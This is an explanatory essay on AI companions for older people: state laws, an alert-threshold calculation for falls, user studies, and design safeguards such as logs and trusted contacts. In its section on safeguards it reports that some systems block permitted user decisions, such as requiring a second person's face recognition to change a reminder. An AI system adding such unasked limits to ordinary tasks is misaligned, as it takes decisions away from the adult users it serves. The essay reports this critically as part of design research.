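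New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. ElliQ fits that description well. Companies must remind users that they are not talking to a human, and must have a way of detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and referring users to a crisis service. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

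California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires companies to have a plan for handling users' suicidal thoughts, and it lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Its protection against deception is weaker for confused adults, because a company must disclose that its companion is artificial only if a reasonable person would be misled, and must repeat the reminder only to users it knows are children. Lawmakers in other states considered companion bills during 2026, and they also gave much of their attention to children.

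Both state laws require a company to direct a suicidal user to sources of help, but neither settles whether the companion may also tell the user's family. Neither law limits what the companion may pass on about a fall, a low mood or a missed meal, so for most alerts the user has to rely on general privacy law and the company's terms.

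## When a companion should alert someone else

When an AI companion hears a thud, it can alert someone, ask its user what happened or do nothing. If the user can speak for herself, her answer should usually decide whether the companion alerts someone. Otherwise, a short calculation helps it choose.

### The threshold for an alert

Let p be the chance that the user needs help and cannot ask for it. Let B be the harm that an alert would avert in that case, such as a night on the floor. Let C be the harm of an unwanted alert, such as a frightened daughter, a wasted journey and a loss of privacy. On average, sending an alert averts p × B of harm and causes (1 − p) × C, so it is worth sending when p is greater than C/(B + C).

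Few people could put numbers on B and C, but a user could say how many needless calls to her daughter she would accept to avoid one night on the floor. If she says five, B is five times C and the threshold is one in six, or 17%. If she says 50, the threshold is about 2%.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that each day there is a 1 in 500 chance that a woman falls and can neither get up nor call for help. Her sensor detects 95% of these falls, but it also reports a fall on 2% of the days when nothing is wrong, perhaps because she has dropped a pan. Over 10,000 days (about 27 years), she would have 20 such falls, and the sensor would detect 19 of them. It would also give about 200 false alarms. When it reports a fall, the chance that she needs help is therefore only 19 in 219, or about 9%. The sensor is fairly accurate, but most of its alarms are false because such falls are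 rare.

Now the companion asks, "Are you all right?" Suppose she fails to answer 90% of the time when she is in trouble and 10% of the time when she isn't, because she is in the bath or has taken out her hearing aid. She would then fail to answer after about 17 of the 19 detected falls and 20 of the 200 false alarms, so if she doesn't answer, p rises to 17 in 37, or about 46%. If she does answer, p drops to about 1%. Some risk remains because the software might mistake a groan for "fine", or she might be too dazed to know she is hurt.

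| What the companion has to go on | Chance that she needs help and can't ask | Needless alerts per real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reports a fall | 9% | 10.5 |
| Sensor reports a fall, and she doesn't answer | 46% | 1.2 |
| Sensor reports a fall, and she answers | 1% | 95 |

For the woman who would accept five needless calls, the sensor's report alone does not justify calling her daughter, but calling is justified if the companion asks her and she doesn't answer. A companion that couldn't ask would have to either ignore every alarm or send her daughter about 200 false alerts. One that can ask sends 20 false alerts and still gets help after 17 of the 20 falls.

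Asking first is also better for the woman who would accept 50 needless calls to catch one more fall. It spares her daughter 180 false alerts but misses two more falls, so it is better for anyone who would accept fewer than about 95 needless calls per extra fall caught, ignoring the minute or two of delay. If her companion couldn't speak, though, the woman would want it to send an alert on the sensor's report alone.

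These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The sensor's report alone would mean a 49% chance that the woman needed help if she were frailer and had a 1 in 50 chance of such a fall each day, but only about a 1% chance if she were fitter and her daily risk were 1 in 5,000. A single rule will therefore suit few customers. Silence may also be weaker evidence than assumed, because a loud television could both set off the sensor and drown out the question. If silence were only three times as likely after a real fall as after a false alarm, the probability that she needed help would rise to only 22%. Ringing her phone or flashing a light would then give the companion better evidence than repeating the question.

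Real alarms can be much less reliable than the invented sensor. In the Berlin study of motion sensors and fall detectors, about one alarm in 86 was an emergency. Sending every alarm straight to a relative would therefore suit only someone willing to accept about 85 needless alerts for each real one.

C also depends on who receives the alert. For each real emergency, the woman might accept 50 needless checks by a call-centre operator who speaks to her through the device, five needless calls to her daughter, or one needlessly broken front door. Her thresholds would be 2%, 17% and 50%. The sensor's report would justify connecting the operator, and silence would justify calling her daughter. Neither would quite justify breaking down the door, so a neighbour with a key should look in first.

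Waiting longer for an answer raises p but lowers B, because an alert averts less harm if she has already been on the floor for hours. After a suspected fall, the companion should probably wait only minutes before alerting someone.

### Why a refusal is not just another cost

When the 84-year-old who tripped on her rug says, "I'm fine. Don't tell my daughter," her answer is both evidence that she doesn't need rescuing and a decision about who may know. A designer might be tempted to include that decision in the formula by adding the harm of overruling her to C.

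The trouble is that a large enough B outweighs any C. Suppose a cautious company decides that a missed injury is 1,000 times as bad as a needless alert. Even if it then multiplies C by ten because she has refused, the threshold is still slightly below the 1% risk that remains after she answers. The companion would tell her daughter after every fall, however clearly she objected.

The formula is a way to guess what a user would want when she can't say. If a capable user has said she doesn't want her daughter told, the companion doesn't need to guess and should not tell the daughter, whatever the value of B. It can still warn the user of the risks.

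Her refusal covers only telling her daughter about this fall, so if she stops answering ten minutes later, the companion should call for help. It also covers only risks to herself, so the companion could still raise an alert about a gas leak in a block of flats. If her answers make no sense, the companion should connect her to a nurse rather than judge her mental capacity itself.

Most of what a companion might notice is less urgent than a fall. If its user has sounded low for a fortnight or has stopped mentioning lunch, the companion has plenty of time to tell her so and ask whether she would like anyone else to know. She can speak for herself, so the calculation doesn't justify alerting someone without telling her.

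### Whom the companion works for

Using the woman's own view of B and C assumes that the companion works for her. *Dynamic Agent Affiliation* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) asked people whether it should. In a method called speed dating, participants reacted to a quick series of illustrated stories. In these stories, the user of an AI agent (software that can act on someone's behalf) and her carers wanted different things. In one, the agent goes with a woman to an appointment, and her son later asks it about the visit. The 38 participants were 18 healthy older people, ten people in the early stages of cognitive decline, and the main carers of those ten.

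Participants expected the agent to work for the older person at first and gradually shift to working for the carers as the person declined. Healthy people wanted it to make the decisions they would make themselves, while those in decline preferred it to decide as their carers would, partly because they worried about being a burden. People without children were more willing to hand control to the agent itself, which is worrying because they may also have nobody to notice if it makes bad decisions.

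Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) used the same method in a second study, *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*. They interviewed 16 people who considered themselves healthy and nine pairs of someone with memory problems and a carer. The healthy group wanted an agent that stayed in the background and did only what they told it. Several people with memory problems wanted it to speak up for them when they no longer could, and a 70-year-old woman thought it should be part of her legal paperwork, like a will. Carers wanted the final say because they felt responsible for what happened.

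Not all people with memory problems welcomed reports to their families. A man of 69 said that if he often made mistakes with money, "my children need to know". A woman of 71 feared that her children would ask the agent about her driving and that it would "rat you out". Carers wanted to know about danger but feared a constant stream of alerts. A woman of 64 who looked after her husband thought the alerts would just stress her.

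The difference between the healthy and declining groups is less clear than it seems. Seven of the 16 "healthy" participants said in a questionnaire that they had memory problems, so the groups differed partly in how people saw themselves. The declining participants were interviewed alongside the carers they depended on, which may have made them more willing to give up control. Everyone was responding to drawings rather than to the experience of living with an agent.

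Even if people want a companion to start acting for someone else, letting the software decide when would be risky. A user might not realise that the companion she confided in last year now acts for her son. A better model is a solicitor whose client loses mental capacity. The solicitor may take instructions from someone the client appointed, but still acts for the client. A companion could likewise keep working for its user while someone she had chosen made the decisions she no longer could.

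### Keeping secrets from the children

Older people already control who knows what about their care, and their reasons can be hard for others to see. For *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) visited ten low-income Americans who had noticed their own cognitive decline. They interviewed each person three times, about a week apart, together with someone who helped them. Five of the ten helpers were friends or neighbours, and only one was an adult child.

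Many participants readily told neighbours about needs they hid from their children. One 86-year-old woman, who used a power wheelchair and had a catheter, needed help putting on her trousers every morning. Her next-door neighbour usually helped her, and other friends filled in. She left her front door unlocked for them. She made sure her son didn't find out. He worked full time and had three children, and she wanted to be independent of him for as long as she could.

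The woman was already getting the help she needed from people she had chosen. A companion might well treat her unlocked door and her new need for help with dressing as reasons to alert her son. An alert might have led him to arrange something safer, or to end an arrangement that worked. Without telling him, the companion could offer to look for a safer way to let the neighbours in, such as a key safe.

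The secrecy also did harm. Participants skipped meals, put off baths and cancelled medical appointments to avoid asking too much of anyone. Their homes were so full of belongings that some rooms had only a narrow path through them. They made these compromises to stay at home, but Lee and colleagues think the compromises were making a forced move more likely. Their helpers never mentioned the problems either. A companion that kept every secret and did nothing else would leave people with the same problems.

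A companion could instead arrange help without reporting on anyone. Participants in Lee and colleagues' study often got help by adding a small favour to a trip someone was already making, such as collecting a prescription from a pharmacy a neighbour was about to visit. With its user's agreement, a companion could look for these overlaps and ask the neighbour to pick up a package, without saying what was in it or who else was helping. Lee and colleagues also suggest matching information to the relationship, so that a nearby friend gets one practical detail and distant family get a brief summary later. They did not show participants an agent or test one, so it is unclear whether people would find this helpful or meddlesome.

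### Safeguards that take over

Some AI systems already give relatives a formal role. Meng and colleagues identified five kinds of safeguard in their study of people with cognitive impairment. Systems limited what the AI would say, brought in other people at important moments, prompted users to think for themselves, discouraged very long chats, and gave warnings or controls over data.

Systems could involve other people too readily. A man of 60 with mild impairment could not change the time of a reminder without a second person's face recognition. Some health apps sent abnormal readings straight to carers instead of showing them to the user. A man of 67, also mildly impaired, said "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity" when he objected to having to consult his family about things he could decide himself.

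Warnings didn't always give people more control. A man of 69 was uneasy when a system announced that it was recording, because he didn't understand what that meant. A man of 65 did understand and held back, saying, "I don't dare to say everything." This is only one remark, but it supports the worry that people tell a companion less once they know it may share what they say.

Some restrictions can become welcome as an illness gets worse. A 69-year-old man with moderate impairment said that limited information would have made him angry earlier in his illness, but now it was "just right for me". Meng and colleagues recommend adjusting the safeguards over time and relaxing them for people who show good judgement in minor decisions. They also want users to be able to say which decisions they can still make alone.

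*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) offers a more detailed way to do this. The paper has no new data, but it separates four things that people may mean by autonomy: making decisions, pursuing their own goals, controlling the device, and using it responsibly among other people. It suggests setting an agent's independence separately for each stage of a task. For an alert, the stages might be noticing a problem, asking about it, deciding whom to tell, and sending the message. A user could let her companion notice problems and ask about them freely, but send a message only if she agrees or doesn't respond.

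An found no studies that explicitly addressed responsible use among other people, which for a listening device would include what happens to visitors' conversations.

### Features that make refusal possible

A pause control is the simplest protection for visitors and private conversations. Chandra and Navneet list a microphone mute among the existing controls on Amazon's Alexa. The companion can't hear a fall while it is paused, and its user may forget to turn it back on, so the pause should end after a period that she chooses. Pausing should also be private, because a user whose daughter gets a message each time will soon have to explain her reasons.

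If a companion analyses an older person's speech inside the home and then deletes it, the company has no recordings to lose, sell or search for signs of dementia five years later. The companion could still send her daughter a detailed report, though, and a small device may recognise speech less well than a data centre and so give more false alarms.

Separate permissions for each recipient give more direct control over what relatives learn. A nurse might receive blood pressure readings, a neighbour might be asked to knock, and a son might hear only that his mother needs a call. The permissions should cover how much detail the companion sends as well as who gets it.

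Pictures can also be less detailed. *A Glimpse, Not a Gaze* (Li, Katsuragawa and Wallace, 2026) describes a plan to test AI-generated sketches as an alternative to video. For ten days, older people and their adult children would report what they were doing, their mood and whether they were free to talk, then see a matching sketch. They would say whether they would share it with the other person or want to receive one like it. Afterwards they would sort the sketches into groups such as "Happy to Share" and "Never Share".

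The paper gives no results. The study can show which sketches people would share, but not whether software could accurately turn camera footage into a sketch, because the researchers make the sketches in advance and choose them based on what people report about themselves. A sketch also hides less than it seems to. It would spare a woman from being seen undressed, but her son could still see that she was in bed at noon.

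A log would let the user check what the companion has done. It should record each message, who received it and what prompted it, in plain words that the companion can read aloud. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) proposes a related design for professionals, in which the software checks its authority before each action and records why each task exists. It also keeps consent separate from the software that plans tasks, so that an update to the planner can't silently change what the person agreed to. Both ideas would be at least as useful to the person being monitored as to professionals. But the log would also record the user's falls and bad days, so a visiting relative shouldn't be able to open it without her permission.

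Emergency-only alerts need the fewest decisions and are the best default for a user who has not chosen anything else. The companion would contact people only if it suspected an emergency and the user didn't respond. It would not tell anyone about a slow decline without the user's permission, but the user would probably not lose much, because the evidence that passive monitoring of slow decline helps anyone is weak.

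Rules for declining capacity take more thought, and she has to make them while she still has capacity. She should name who will decide when the rules take effect, preferably someone other than the person who will receive the alerts, and specify what will change and what will stay private. For example, she might let her daughter receive all fall alerts after a doctor's assessment, but never anything she told the companion before that date. In the study by Chang and colleagues, a 69-year-old man with memory problems imagined two family meetings about such changes, one without the agent to deal with the family's feelings and another to give it agreed instructions.

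### Naming a contact in a chatbot

At least one general chatbot now lets adults choose someone for it to alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May, for users who may be at risk of suicide. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained staff then reviews the case. OpenAI aims to complete most reviews within an hour. If the reviewers are concerned, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message includes no details or transcripts of the chat.

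OpenAI's alert for suicide risk has much in common with a good fall alert. The user chooses the recipient beforehand and hears about the alert before it goes out, a person checks what the software flagged, and the message reveals little. OpenAI does not describe a way to veto a particular message, though users can remove the contact at any time. The lack of a veto may be reasonable when the risk is suicide, since severe distress can affect the decision to refuse help, and the user agreed to the arrangement in advance.

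But the feature is of limited use to many older people. It doesn't cover falls, confusion or an invitation to meet a stranger, so it would not have helped Thongbue Wongbandue. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that the feature did not work in voice mode in September, which people with poor eyesight or stiff hands might prefer. It was also hard to find. A colleague of the reporter opened a new account and saw no mention of it, and when she asked about it, ChatGPT at first suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures.

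### Who really sets the threshold

All this assumes that the user chooses her own settings, but whoever pays for the companion will often choose them. A daughter who buys it may enter her own phone number and switch on every alert before her mother has spoken to it. A council or insurer may want reports because it is paying for care. A 71-year-old woman in the study by Meng and colleagues said her son had configured some of her settings and checked what could be turned on. He may have chosen well, but few people change settings that already work.

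Makers could reduce this problem by keeping every non-emergency alert off until the user turns it on herself, in a conversation without the buyer. A buyer who dislikes her choices could stop paying, which would put pressure on her, but at least everyone would know about it.

Another objection is that many users could not manage such settings. With five recipients and six kinds of information, a user would have to make 30 choices, which is too many for most people, let alone someone with dementia. Another of Meng and colleagues' participants, a 66-year-old woman with mild impairment, complained that features meant to help her had turned tasks she could do alone into long procedures involving other people.

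A companion can avoid most of this by asking one question when it matters, such as "Would you like me to tell Anna about this?", and remembering the answer if the user wants it to. A user who can't reliably answer even that question needs someone to help set the rules for alerts, review them every few months, and watch for signs that the user dislikes the device.

Liability is probably the hardest problem, because the company that makes a companion and the woman who lives with it have different reasons to want an alert sent. The company could face a lawsuit and bad publicity if the companion detected a fall but didn't report it, while a needless alert usually just annoys the customer. Suppose the woman would accept five needless calls for each real emergency, but the company bears all the harm of a missed fall and only a fiftieth of the harm of a needless alert. She would want an alert sent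 only if the chance of an emergency was above 17%, while the company would want one sent above 0.4%. The chance is still 1% after she says she is fine, so the company would do best to alert her daughter every time the sensor signalled a fall. Her daughter would get about 200 needless alerts instead of 20, and might start to ignore them.

Lawmakers could bring the company's threshold closer to the woman's by protecting companies that follow a user's clear, recorded instructions, as long as the device worked properly and the user understood the risk. They could also require companies to publish how many alerts were needless and how many emergencies they missed. Without those figures, a buyer can't tell a careful companion from one that alerts someone every time.
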